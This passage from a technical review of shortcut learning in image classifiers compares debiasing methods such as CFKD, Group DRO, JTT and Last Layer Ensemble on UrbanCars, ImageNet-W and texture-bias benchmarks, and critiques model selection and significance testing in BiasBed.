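The table gives mean accuracy over the four groups, followed by worst-group accuracy, both in per cent. All methods except CFKD had the true group labels.

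| Dataset | Before repair | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
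| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
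| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

CFKD had the highest mean group accuracy on six of the nine datasets and the highest worst-group accuracy on four. Averaged over all nine, it gained 19 points of mean group accuracy, compared with 14 for RR-ClArC, 11 for P-ClArC, 7 for Group DRO and 4 for DFR. On asymmetric Camelyon17, it gained nothing and lowered worst-group accuracy. Delzer and Bender could not find the reason, partly because a layperson cannot judge whether an edited tissue image is realistic.

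The ranking is not entirely fair to the older methods. DFR had to reuse training images, usually 32, and in most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly. DFR gained ten points on Follicles, where it had 372 images and the network did not yet fit them all. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it had to repair one that had already memorised most of the exceptions.

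CFKD, however, had access to better information than any other method, because Delzer and Bender replaced the human expert who acts as its teacher with a network trained on balanced data. The network judged four edits of each of 1,000 images, about 4,000 judgements in total, while a person could label the cue in every original image with 1,000. A human expert using CFKD would not need to know the cue in advance, which is a real advantage, but would still have to do the judging. Bender helped to invent CFKD, so this is not an independent test of it.

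Model selection was the larger problem. With two validation images in a minority group, accuracy in that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one image moves the mean over the four groups by 12.5 points. In the symmetric datasets, a model that is right half the time in both minority groups has a one-in-sixteen chance of getting all four of their validation images right. P-ClArC had at least 52 combinations of settings to try. If every combination produced a model like this, and their errors were independent, about three would get all four images right. DFR and Group DRO had few settings to tune, so there were fewer chances to select a model that was merely lucky.

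Delzer and Bender repeated the experiments with group labels recovered from heatmaps, which gives a rough measure of this luck. For Squares, these labels were almost identical to the true ones, so the scores should hardly have changed. Yet the mean group accuracy of RR-ClArC on the symmetric version rose from 79.6% to 86.8%, and that of P-ClArC on the asymmetric version fell from 85.2% to 76.2%. Differences of seven to nine points between methods can therefore arise by chance in this setting. CFKD's lead on symmetric Squares is larger, but many other differences in the table are not.

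### A constructed test and an independent one

All the test sets so far contain a cue that researchers had identified beforehand. A method that does well on them may still fail on images that someone else collected for another purpose. Zhiheng Li, Anthony Hoogs and Chenliang Xu ran both kinds of test in *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (2022), which introduced the method DebiAN.

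The constructed test was Biased Action Recognition, which has training photographs of six actions in typical places, such as climbing on a rock face, and test photographs of the same actions in unusual places, such as climbing on ice. LfF raised accuracy from 51.9% to 63.0%. The independent test used scene classifiers trained on Places and tested on LSUN, a separate collection of scene photographs. ERM scored 79.3% and LfF scored 71.1%.

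LSUN differs from Places in many ways, so neither score shows how much a classifier relies on any particular cue. But both classifiers were tested on the same photographs, so the eight-point difference comes from the training method. In Biased Action Recognition, many of the images that LfF emphasises show actions in unusual places. Places was not built around a single shortcut, so the images LfF emphasises there may be untypical or wrongly labelled scenes, and giving them more weight would make the classifier worse at ordinary ones. *Change is Hard* reports a similar contrast within one protocol, where LfF gained 5.9 points on Waterbirds and lost 6.7 on ImageNet backgrounds.

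## What happens when an image contains more than one shortcut?

Waterbirds and the usual CelebA task each test one known shortcut, but real photographs contain many cues. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) tested whether methods that suppress one shortcut make a classifier rely more on another. They named this pattern after the arcade game in which a new mole pops up whenever the player hits one.

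### UrbanCars and its three gaps

Li and colleagues built the UrbanCars dataset by pasting a car and a smaller object onto a background. The classifier has to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. The background is either urban (an alley, a crosswalk) or rural (a forest road, a field road), and the object is either urban (a fire hydrant, a stop sign) or rural (a cow, a horse). In training, the background and the object each match the car type in 95% of images, independently of each other.

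| Background | Object | Share of training images | Number out of 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Common | 90.25% | 7,220 |
| Uncommon | Common | 4.75% | 380 |
| Common | Uncommon | 4.75% | 380 |
| Uncommon | Uncommon | 0.25% | 20 |

Each row contains both car types, so there are eight groups. The two smallest have ten training images each. The test set is divided equally among the eight groups. Wang and Lu report that it has 1,000 images, or 125 per group.

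ID accuracy here weights the groups by their shares of the training data. Li and colleagues subtract from it the accuracy on each of the three rarer kinds of image:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{Gap}_{\text{bg}}&=\text{Acc}_{\text{ID}}-\text{Acc}(\text{only background uncommon})\\ \text{Gap}_{\text{obj}}&=\text{Acc}_{\text{ID}}-\text{Acc}(\text{only object uncommon})\\ \text{Gap}_{\text{both}}&=\text{Acc}_{\text{ID}}-\text{Acc}(\text{both uncommon})\end{aligned}$$

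A ResNet-50 trained by ERM had an ID accuracy of 97.6%. Its accuracy was 82.3% when only the background was uncommon (a gap of 15.3 points), 86.4% when only the object was (11.2 points), and 28.4% when both were (69.2 points). The last gap is far larger than the other two combined. When only one shortcut is misleading, the other still points to the right answer and can help the car outweigh the misleading one.

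Worst-group accuracy mostly reflects performance on images in which both cues mislead, so it may not reveal that a method has reduced reliance on one cue while increasing reliance on the other. Li and colleagues trained Group DRO with labels for the background only. The background gap was 4.2 points, compared with 14.6 for ERM, but the object gap was 26.9 points, compared with 11.3 for ERM. (The ERM figures differ slightly from those above because Li and colleagues used only background labels to choose when to stop training.) Accuracy rose from 29.3% to 39.5% on the hardest images, where both cues were uncommon, but fell from 86.5% to 69.1% on images where only the object was uncommon.

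### Does a wider gap mean more reliance?

Balancing the backgrounds can lead a network to rely more on the object. Of the 400 training images with an uncommon background, 380 have the common object. Once the two backgrounds count equally, the background no longer predicts the car type, but the object still predicts it correctly 95% of the time.

The object gap can also widen without any change in how much the network relies on the object. *Peel, Don't Whack* demonstrates this for a linear classifier with independent cues and unlimited training data. Each cue contributes a fixed amount $s$ to the score, which depends on how often it agrees with the label in training ($p$):

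$$M=s_{\text{car}}\pm s_{\text{bg}}\pm s_{\text{obj}}, \qquad s=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A cue counts as positive if it agrees with the image's label and negative if it doesn't, and the prediction is correct if $M>0$. With $p=0.95$, the background and the object each have a weight of 2.9. Suppose the car's visible features are less reliable, with $p=0.9$, and so have a weight of 2.2. The table shows the scores for images in which the car's features agree with the label.

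| Image | Score with both shortcuts | Score after removing the background's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Both common | 8.1 | 5.1 |
| Only background uncommon | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| Only object uncommon | 2.2 | −0.7 |
| Both uncommon | −3.7 | −0.7 |

The object shifts the score by 2.9 in both columns, but images where only the object is uncommon go from being classified correctly to incorrectly. The background had happened to cancel out the misleading object in these images. The lowest score still rises, from −3.7 to −0.7.

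The results of Li and colleagues allow a rough test of the two explanations. Their object gap covers only images with a common background. A fairer measure of reliance on the object compares accuracy on images with common and uncommon objects, giving both kinds of background equal weight. This requires the accuracy on images with two common cues, which can be calculated from the ID accuracy and the three gaps. The last column of the table shows the result, along with the same measure for the background when only the object had labels. Domain Independent trains a separate output layer for each value of the labelled cue.

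| Labelled cue | Method | Gap for the unlabelled cue | Loss averaged over the labelled cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | ERM | 11.3 | 33.4 |
| Background | Group DRO | 26.9 | 40.5 |
| Background | Domain Independent | 27.0 | 27.9 |
| Background | Subsampling | 36.4 | 37.7 |
| Background | DFR | 13.6 | 32.0 |
| Object | ERM | 15.4 | 37.4 |
| Object | Group DRO | 31.4 | 43.8 |
| Object | Domain Independent | 36.1 | 38.3 |
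| Object | Subsampling | 60.2 | 64.2 |
| Object | DFR | 19.1 | 38.5 |

All eight debiased classifiers have a wider gap for the unlabelled cue than ERM, but most of the widening disappears in the last column. With background labels, Domain Independent more than doubles the object gap, although its average loss from an uncommon object is smaller than ERM's. Group DRO shows a moderate increase in reliance, of six or seven points, and only subsampling with object labels shows a large one, of 27 points. Balancing by object leaves 800 of the 8,000 training images, which may be enough to learn backgrounds but not car types. Lost support seems to explain much of the pattern, although accuracy is an imperfect measure of reliance because it cannot rise above 100%.

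Experiments in *Peel, Don't Whack*, which remove a network's reliance on a cue by editing that cue at random in every training image, support the same explanation. In a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second shortcut, randomising the background lowered accuracy on images with only a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomising the watermark lowered accuracy on images with only a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background randomised, to 85.8% with the watermark randomised, and to 98.2% with both randomised.

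The losses were larger with more shortcuts. One network was trained to tell cats from dogs in images with eight artificial cues, the first four of which were randomised during training. It lost 42.4 points on images where only cues from the second four were misleading, so its robustness to the first four did not carry over to the rest.

### Small gaps at low accuracy

Methods that use labels for both shortcuts can reduce all three gaps, but sometimes they do so by becoming less accurate on everything. The table converts the gaps reported by Li and colleagues back into accuracies.

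| Method | ID | Only background uncommon | Only object uncommon | Both uncommon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| Domain Independent | 89.0% | 86.8% | 88.0% | 89.4% |
| Subsampling | 71.1% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| DFR | 89.7% | 79.0% | 82.8% | 44.5% |

Subsampling has a gap of only 6.3 points when both cues are uncommon, but its ID accuracy is 71.1%. It also cuts the background gap from 15.3 to 4.7 points, but its accuracy on images with an uncommon background is 16 points lower than ERM's. Its accuracy is low because equalising the eight groups leaves only ten images in each, or 80 in total. Domain Independent keeps all 8,000 images and does much better. Group DRO also has a smaller gap than ERM on images with an uncommon background, but its accuracy on them is slightly lower.

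DFR retrains only the last layer, using the same kind of balanced subset as subsampling in these tests. It helps less than subsampling when both cues are uncommon and both have labels, but it does less damage when one cue has no labels. With only object labels, its background gap is 19.1 points, compared with 60.2 for subsampling. Li and colleagues therefore consider last-layer retraining the more cautious choice when some shortcuts may be unknown.

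### Why inferred groups reveal one shortcut at a time

JTT and EIIL use an early ERM model to guess which images conflict with the shortcut. In UrbanCars, the guess depends on when that model stops training. Li and colleagues compared ERM's predictions on balanced validation images with the labels for each cue. After one epoch (a full pass through the training data), the predictions matched the background in 82.6% of images and the object in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%.

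| Method | First model trained for | Background gap | Object gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | – | 15.3 | 11.2 |
| JTT | 1 epoch | 8.1 | 13.3 |
| JTT | 2 epochs | 23.3 | 5.3 |
| EIIL | 1 epoch | 4.2 | 24.7 |
| EIIL | 2 epochs | 21.5 | 6.8 |

When the first model in Just Train Twice (JTT) is stopped after one epoch, it mostly misclassifies images with uncommon backgrounds, so the second stage corrects for the background. Stopping after two epochs reverses the result. With 40 to 60 epochs, the range used for JTT on Waterbirds, JTT had almost the same gaps as empirical risk minimization (ERM). Li and colleagues also added a second biased network to Learning from Failure, hoping that each biased network would learn a different shortcut, but all three gaps were slightly wider than ERM's.

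The background and the object are equally correlated with the label, so something else must make the background easier to learn. Fazla and Hashemi's analysis suggests that this is the strength of the feature. In their simplified model, a spurious cue initially dominates if $\beta^s(2\alpha-1)>\beta^c$, where $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the spurious and true features and $\alpha$ is the share of bias-aligned images. In UrbanCars, $2\alpha-1$ is 0.9 for both cues. The background fills most of the picture, while the object fits in a square a quarter as wide as the image, so the background is plausibly the stronger feature.

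Measures of what a network learns first can also miss the second shortcut. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) uses a mathematical approximation of training to measure how "available" a cue is to a network. In one test, most of the images showed landbirds, so always answering "landbird" was a shortcut that worked 78% of the time. Another cue agreed with 95% of the labels and influenced the test predictions more than the true label did, but the measure ranked it below the true label.

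### ImageNet-W: a watermark that means "carton"

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet that nobody had added deliberately. Many training images in the "carton" class, which contains cardboard boxes, have Chinese writing across the middle, such as the name of a carton factory, but none of the validation images in that class do. To test whether classifiers rely on this writing, Li and colleagues made ImageNet-W by laying semi-transparent Chinese characters over every ImageNet validation image.

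With text over the middle of each picture, ResNet-50's accuracy over all 1,000 classes fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points from 48%. The rise is clearer evidence of a shortcut than the fall, because the text could make any object harder to recognise. The average probability that the network gave to "carton" increased by only 7.6 percentage points, so carton predictions probably account for less than half of the lost accuracy.

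The size of the effect also depends on the watermark's text. ImageNet-W repeats the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times. When Li and colleagues used the Chinese numerals from one to six instead, overall accuracy fell by 6.1 points and accuracy on cartons rose by 22. The English word "shortcut" lowered overall accuracy by 6.4 points and raised accuracy on cartons by 8. For ImageNet-W, they chose the text with the largest effect, which also looks most like the watermarks in the training images. The 26.7-point drop is therefore close to a worst case for watermarks in general.

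### Are the changes on ImageNet large enough to count?

Li and colleagues measured how much ImageNet classifiers rely on watermarks, textures and backgrounds, using the BG-gap from ImageNet-9 for backgrounds. They retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 with 12 existing methods and report that each method increased reliance on at least one shortcut relative to ERM.

Many of these changes are tiny. Eleven methods widened the background gap, which was 5.19 points for ERM. The smallest increase was 0.14 points, or about six of the 4,050 test images. JTT widened the watermark gap from 25.4 to 26.4 points, a relative increase of 4%. The validation set has 50 cartons, so each image accounts for two points of the carton measure. Nine methods increased this measure, each by one to four images.

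Li and colleagues mention no repeated runs for ImageNet, but their baseline gives a rough idea of how much the results can vary. Retraining ResNet-50's last layer by ERM, with no debiasing, shrank the rise in carton accuracy from 40 to 30 points and narrowed the watermark gap by 1.24 points. Among the seven methods that widened the watermark gap, only EIIL changed it by more than 1.24 points. All the methods also share one ERM baseline, so if that run happened to have small gaps, every method would look slightly worse.

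Whether a method narrows or widens a gap can also depend on the training procedure. When Li and colleagues trained whole networks instead of just the last layer, JTT reduced the watermark gap from 26.6 to 15.7 points. Learning from Failure and DebiAN also reduced it, although both had widened it slightly in the last-layer tests. But all three methods widened the background gap in both settings, by 1.2 to 2.6 points when the whole network was trained.

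The evidence from UrbanCars is stronger. Each result is an average of six runs, although Li and colleagues do not report the spread. Cutout, which blanks out part of each training image, increased the background gap from 15.3 to 15.8 points, a change too small to interpret, but CutMix increased it to 45.0 points. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to area, which may reward a network for recognising large backgrounds. CutMix also lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 73.9% to 47.4%.

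### Pretrained models

Li and colleagues ran the same ImageNet tests on networks with other kinds of pretraining. The table compares four of these pretraining methods with ordinary training, all using the ViT-B/16 architecture. SWAG was pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, while MoCo v3 and MAE learned from ImageNet images without labels.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Watermark gap | Rise in carton accuracy | Background gap |
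|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 81.1% | 6.7 | 26 | 5.4 |
| SWAG, new last layer only | 81.9% | 7.8 | 18 | 10.4 |
| SWAG, fully fine-tuned | 85.3% | 5.4 | 24 | 4.4 |
| MoCo v3, new last layer only | 76.7% | 16.0 | 22 | 7.8 |
| MAE, fully fine-tuned | 83.7% | 4.6 | 24 | 4.5 |

The two SWAG models had the same pretraining, but one has more than twice the background gap of the other, so the effect depends on how engineers adapt the network as well as on the pretraining data. Even CLIP, which learned from images with captions and had no further training on ImageNet, gained 12 to 16 points on cartons when the watermark was added. Li and colleagues found many watermarked cartons in LAION, a web collection used to train some versions of CLIP.

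Some apparent amplification in these tests comes from measuring reliance on a shortcut by the gap between accuracy on normal images and accuracy on altered ones. On images redrawn in the style of paintings, which changes their texture, a model called Greedy Soup has a gap of 59.6 points, compared with 57.2 for an ordinary network of the same design. By the paper's criterion, Greedy Soup relies more on texture. But it is also more accurate on those images, at 21.4% compared with 18.8% for the ordinary network. Its gap is larger only because its accuracy advantage on normal images is even greater.

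### Last Layer Ensemble

The obvious remedy is to edit every known shortcut in the training images. Li and colleagues found that the edits can interfere with one another. Repainting an image to change its texture, for example, can make a watermark stand out more. Their own method, Last Layer Ensemble (LLE), therefore trains a separate last layer for each type of edit and one for the original images, all on shared features. A further classifier estimates which type of edit $d$ an image most resembles, and its estimates serve as weights for the scores $z_d$ of the last layers:

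$$z(x)=\sum_d P(d\mid x)\,z_d(x)$$

For UrbanCars, LLE swaps backgrounds and objects between the two classes. It reached 96.7% ID accuracy. Accuracy was 2.1 points lower when only the background was uncommon, 2.7 points lower when only the object was, and 5.9 points lower, at 90.8%, when both were. Most of this improvement required training the features too. With frozen features, the gap when both cues were uncommon was 43.3 points.

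On ImageNet, LLE narrowed the watermark gap of a ResNet-50 from 25.4 to 6.2 points and the background gap from 5.2 to 3.8, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. Training a single last layer on all the edits narrowed the watermark gap nearly as much, to 6.7 points, but hardly reduced the background gap, which stayed at 5.1. The separate layers therefore seem to help.

LLE doesn't need a shortcut label for each image, but someone has to know which shortcuts exist and how to edit them. On UrbanCars, it also uses outlines of the car and the object. Its training edits closely resemble the tests, which favours it over methods that have to find the shortcuts themselves. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set with no specific shortcut to correct, LLE's accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 63.5% for ERM. Li and colleagues acknowledge that LLE may amplify shortcuts outside its list, and suggest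 having people identify shortcuts before applying it.

### Newer methods and conflicting results

Work from 2025 and 2026 tries to reduce the need for this knowledge. *Sebra* (Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) uses the order in which a network learns its shortcuts. It removes each image from training once the network classifies it confidently. When the images that are easy because of their background are gone, the network starts to rely on the next cue. The order of removal ranks the images by how many shortcuts they contain. A second stage then trains the network to give similar features to images of the same class with different ranks.

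On UrbanCars, Sebra's three gaps average 10.6 points, compared with 31.9 for ERM and 10.3 for Group DRO with labels for both shortcuts. Sebra's ID accuracy is 92.5%. It needs no shortcut labels for the training images, but Kappiyath and colleagues assume a small labelled validation set to choose settings.

*Peel, Don't Whack* looks for shortcuts by comparing images that the classifier gets wrong, or nearly wrong, with ones it classifies confidently. A language model then turns the differences into proposed edits. On UrbanCars, the method identified both shortcuts, the background and the object, but editing them reliably was harder. With exact tools for swapping them, worst-group accuracy reached 94.1%. With edits made by an image generator, it reached 72.0%, and individual runs ranged from 64.8% to 76.8%.

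A second shortcut does not always make a classifier perform worse. *MiMu* (2025) trained transformers on ImageNet-9 images with backgrounds and watermarks as cues, then tested them on random backgrounds. The performance of networks trained with both cues fell between that of networks trained with only the background cue and that of networks trained with only the watermark, which suggests that networks trained with both relied less on the background because they also used the watermark.

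Results on UrbanCars vary too much between papers to settle how the methods compare. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy is 75.7% in the tables of Kappiyath and colleagues and 80.5% in *Peel, Don't Whack*, but Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2025) report 20.0% in *VB-Mitigator*, with a standard deviation of 14.2 points over five runs. They attribute the failure to the method being designed for one shortcut, but that does not explain why it works elsewhere when its groups combine both cues. For JTT, Kappiyath and colleagues report the lowest accuracy, 33.3%, compared with 71.2% in *Peel, Don't Whack* and 72.5% in *VB-Mitigator*.

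## Does reducing reliance on texture improve accuracy on unfamiliar images?

Unlike a watermark or a background, texture is part of the object. An elephant's skin is good evidence of an elephant, but a classifier that relies on skin alone will fail on a line drawing. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) argued that convolutional neural networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet rely largely on texture, and that shifting them towards shape makes them more accurate and more robust. The claim still motivates new methods, such as *ODF-Net* (2026), which aims to recognise degraded images. Later experiments support a narrower claim. Some training that suppresses texture greatly improves accuracy on sketches and line drawings, but it can reduce accuracy on photographs, and a network's preference for shape poorly predicts its accuracy on other unfamiliar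 images.

### Cue-conflict images and Stylized ImageNet

Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 cue-conflict images, each of which combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They then counted how often a network's answer matched the shape ($n_s$) and how often it matched the texture ($n_t$). Shape bias is the first count as a share of both:

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

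Human observers had a shape bias of 95.9%. The four networks in the test ranged from 17.2% for VGG-16 to 42.9% for AlexNet, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%.

To change this preference, Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized ImageNet, in which every ImageNet photograph takes on the style of a randomly chosen painting. The technique works on the features inside a network. Each feature channel is a grid of numbers that record how strongly some pattern appears at each place in the image. The mean and standard deviation of a channel describe how much of the pattern there is overall, which captures much of the texture, while the arrangement of high and low values carries the layout. Style transfer keeps the arrangement and swaps the two statistics. If $F(x)$ is a channel for the photograph and $F(x')$ the same channel for the painting, the new channel is

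$$F^{\text{new}}=\sigma_{F(x')}\,\frac{F(x)-\mu_{F(x)}}{\sigma_{F(x)}}+\mu_{F(x')}.$$

Suppose a channel has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 in the photograph, and mean 5 and standard deviation 3 in the painting. A value of 4 in the photograph becomes $3\cdot(4-2)/1+5=11$, which is still two standard deviations above the channel's mean. A second network, the decoder, turns the altered features back into a picture.

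A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized ImageNet had a shape bias of 81%. It was also more accurate than a standard-trained model under almost every kind of distortion tested except blur, although its training data included none of these distortions. However, its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for standard training. Training on both the stylized and original images and then fine-tuning on the originals raised accuracy to 76.7%, so the claimed improvement on photographs is 0.6 points over standard training.

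An object-detection test also fits the claim poorly. Mixed training and fine-tuning raised the score from 70.7 to 75.1, but the network trained only on stylised images scored 70.6. If a preference for shape were enough to improve detection, that network should have improved too.

Stylised training removes texture as a clue, but it also exposes the network to a wide variety of colours and patterns. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated these two effects. They trained small networks on 20 ImageNet classes, using edge maps, which resemble line drawings, as an alternative to stylised images. The network trained with edge maps classified 155 of 400 cue-conflict images by shape, compared with 144 for stylised training and 63 for ordinary training. But only stylised training made the network considerably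 more robust to noise, blur and similar corruptions.

The most robust network in that study was trained on stylised edge maps blended with the original photographs. Blending restored the natural textures and sharply reduced shape bias. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylisation helps as data augmentation and that the higher shape bias is a by-product. They also found that retuning only the scale and shift of a trained network's normalisation layers raised both shape bias and robustness considerably. Ordinary training therefore seems to produce usable shape features but give them little weight, much as ERM does with the bird features in Waterbirds.

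### BiasBed: eight methods on ten test sets

Earlier papers on texture bias used different test sets and often did not report how they chose the final model. *BiasBed* (Kalischek, Caye Daudt and colleagues, 2022) trained a ResNet-50 ten times with each of eight methods and tested all of them on the same ten datasets. Four methods change the training images. Stylised ERM uses Stylized ImageNet alone. Debiased trains on images with conflicting cues and splits the label between the shape class and the texture class. The two DeepAugment methods disturb the internal workings of a network that either compresses images (CAE) or sharpens them (EDSR), then pass photographs through it. Three other methods act inside the classifier: pAdaIN swaps feature statistics between images, SagNet adds adversarial training against style, and InfoDrop randomly drops features to discourage reliance on texture.

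The table shows mean accuracy over the ten runs, with the checkpoint chosen by ordinary validation accuracy. The sketches come from a 16-class set, not from ImageNet-Sketch. The last column gives each method's average rank (1 is best) over these six datasets and the cue-conflict images, calculated from the published means.

| Method | ImageNet | Silhouette | Edge | Sketch | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Average rank |
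|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.8% | 47.3% | 22.6% | 56.0% | 2.0% | 22.8% | 5.4 |
| pAdaIN | 73.2% | 43.8% | 22.3% | 56.6% | 1.4% | 21.4% | 7.0 |
| SagNet | 74.2% | 43.3% | 25.3% | 59.2% | 1.5% | 21.8% | 5.9 |
| InfoDrop | 73.3% | 47.8% | 19.0% | 56.7% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 5.3 |
| Stylised ERM | 55.9% | 46.9% | 58.4% | 70.2% | 0.8% | 25.0% | 4.1 |
| Debiased | 74.4% | 48.7% | 30.8% | 60.5% | 2.7% | 27.4% | 2.7 |
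| DeepAugment (CAE) | 73.7% | 51.3% | 34.7% | 63.5% | 2.6% | 27.8% | 2.3 |
| DeepAugment (EDSR) | 72.8% | 51.6% | 31.7% | 61.1% | 2.0% | 26.5% | 3.4 |

Compared with ERM, training only on stylised images raised accuracy by 35.8 points on edge images and 14.2 on sketches, but lowered it by 17.9 points on ImageNet. On ImageNet-A, where ERM already scored very low, correct answers fell from roughly 150 to 60. These losses occur partly because ordinary photographs are unfamiliar to a network trained only on stylised images. Geirhos and colleagues avoided most of the ImageNet loss by training on both.

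More surprisingly, stylised training gave slightly lower accuracy than ERM on silhouettes. Silhouettes contain an outline and no texture, so a network that had learned to use overall shape should do well on them. Stylised training may therefore teach a network to use contours and line-like detail more than the outline of the whole object.

The other methods that alter the training images made smaller gains, with little loss of ImageNet accuracy. The three methods that act inside the network scored close to ERM, and none consistently improved on it. Kalischek and colleagues suspect that changing feature statistics inside a classifier does not reproduce real variation in texture.

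### Choosing the checkpoint

Accuracy on these test sets also varied from one epoch to the next, even after training appeared to have settled. Kalischek and colleagues measured how much a researcher could gain by picking the epoch with the best test score.

| Method | Silhouette, validation choice | Silhouette, best test epoch | Edge, validation choice | Edge, best test epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
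| ERM | 47.3% | 50.8% | 22.6% | 32.6% |
| SagNet | 43.3% | 48.1% | 25.3% | 32.7% |
| pAdaIN | 43.8% | 48.0% | 22.3% | 29.0% |
| InfoDrop | 47.8% | 51.2% | 19.0% | 31.7% |

Picking the best test epoch instead of using the validation rule raised ERM's accuracy on edge images by 10.0 points. Debiased beat ERM by 8.2 points under the validation rule, so using the best test epoch for ERM but the validation rule for Debiased could reverse their ranking. SagNet's lead over ERM on edge images also shrank from 2.7 points to 0.1 when both used the best test epoch.

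Reporting the best test epoch overstates accuracy because it picks the maximum of many fluctuating scores. This favors methods whose accuracy fluctuates more, even if their typical accuracy is no higher. As an alternative, Kalischek and colleagues averaged the last 30 epochs, which gave ERM the same 22.6% on edge images as the validation rule.

### Why no method beat ERM significantly

To compare the methods across datasets, Kalischek and colleagues used the Friedman test, which looks at ranks instead of accuracies. It ranks the $n$ methods on each of $m$ datasets and averages the ranks of each method $i$ into $R_i$. If the methods were equally good, every average would tend towards $(n+1)/2$, or 4.5 for eight methods. The test statistic grows as the averages spread out:

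$$\chi_F^2=\frac{12m}{n(n+1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(R_i-\frac{n+1}{2}\right)^2$$

A correction for small samples then converts it to

$$F_F=\frac{(m-1)\chi_F^2}{m(n-1)-\chi_F^2}.$$

Three of the ten datasets use the same image processing as one of the training methods, so Kalischek and colleagues left them out of a stricter analysis. If all eight methods were equally good, ranks as uneven as the ones they found in this analysis would be very rare ($F_F=4.98$, $p=0.00045$).

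The Friedman test does not identify which methods differ. For that, Kalischek and colleagues compared each pair with the Nemenyi test, which divides the difference in average rank by its standard error:

$$z=\frac{|R_i-R_j|}{\sqrt{n(n+1)/(6m)}}$$

The formula printed in *BiasBed* swaps $m$ and $n$, which would make a given difference in rank count for less as the number of datasets grew. *MARS* (2026), a paper on comparing classifiers, gives the correct formula. The p-values in *BiasBed* are consistent with the correct formula, so the swap seems to be a typo.

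In the stricter analysis, no method was significantly better than ERM. DeepAugment (CAE) came closest, with a p-value of 0.241. pAdaIN was significantly worse than Debiased and DeepAugment (CAE), and no other differences were significant. The ranks reproduce the published $F_F$ only if the stricter analysis still includes ordinary ImageNet, which is not a shifted set for most of the methods. Without ImageNet, $F_F$ rises to about 8, but DeepAugment (CAE)'s lead over ERM is still not significant.

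This result is weak evidence that the methods are equal to ERM, because the test had little chance of finding a difference. With eight methods and seven datasets, two average ranks must differ by about 3.97 places for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. ERM's average rank was 5.4, so another method would have needed an average rank of about 1.4, for example by coming first on five datasets and second on the other two. Debiased beat ERM on all seven datasets, but the p-value was 0.505 because its average rank was only 2.6 places better.

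Debiased looks better in a direct comparison with ERM, which it beat all seven times. If the two were equally good, the chance of either one winning every time would be about 1 in 64. But seven methods were compared with ERM, and any of them could have had such a streak by luck, so this evidence is at most suggestive.

Ranks also discard the size of each difference. Stylised ERM's lead of 35.8 points on edge images counts as five places, while its loss of 1.2 points on ImageNet-A counts as three and a half. *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (2023) raises this objection and adds that including or removing one method can change the conclusion about how two others compare.

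The Nemenyi test also treats each dataset as a single observation, however many times the researchers train each network. On edge images, the standard deviation across ten runs was 3.3 points for ERM and 3.1 for stylised ERM, so chance in training cannot explain a difference of 35.8 points. Stylised training clearly helps on edge images, but the test does not establish that it helps across datasets in general. Kalischek and colleagues warn against reading a non-significant difference as proof of equality.

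### Forty-eight networks with one architecture

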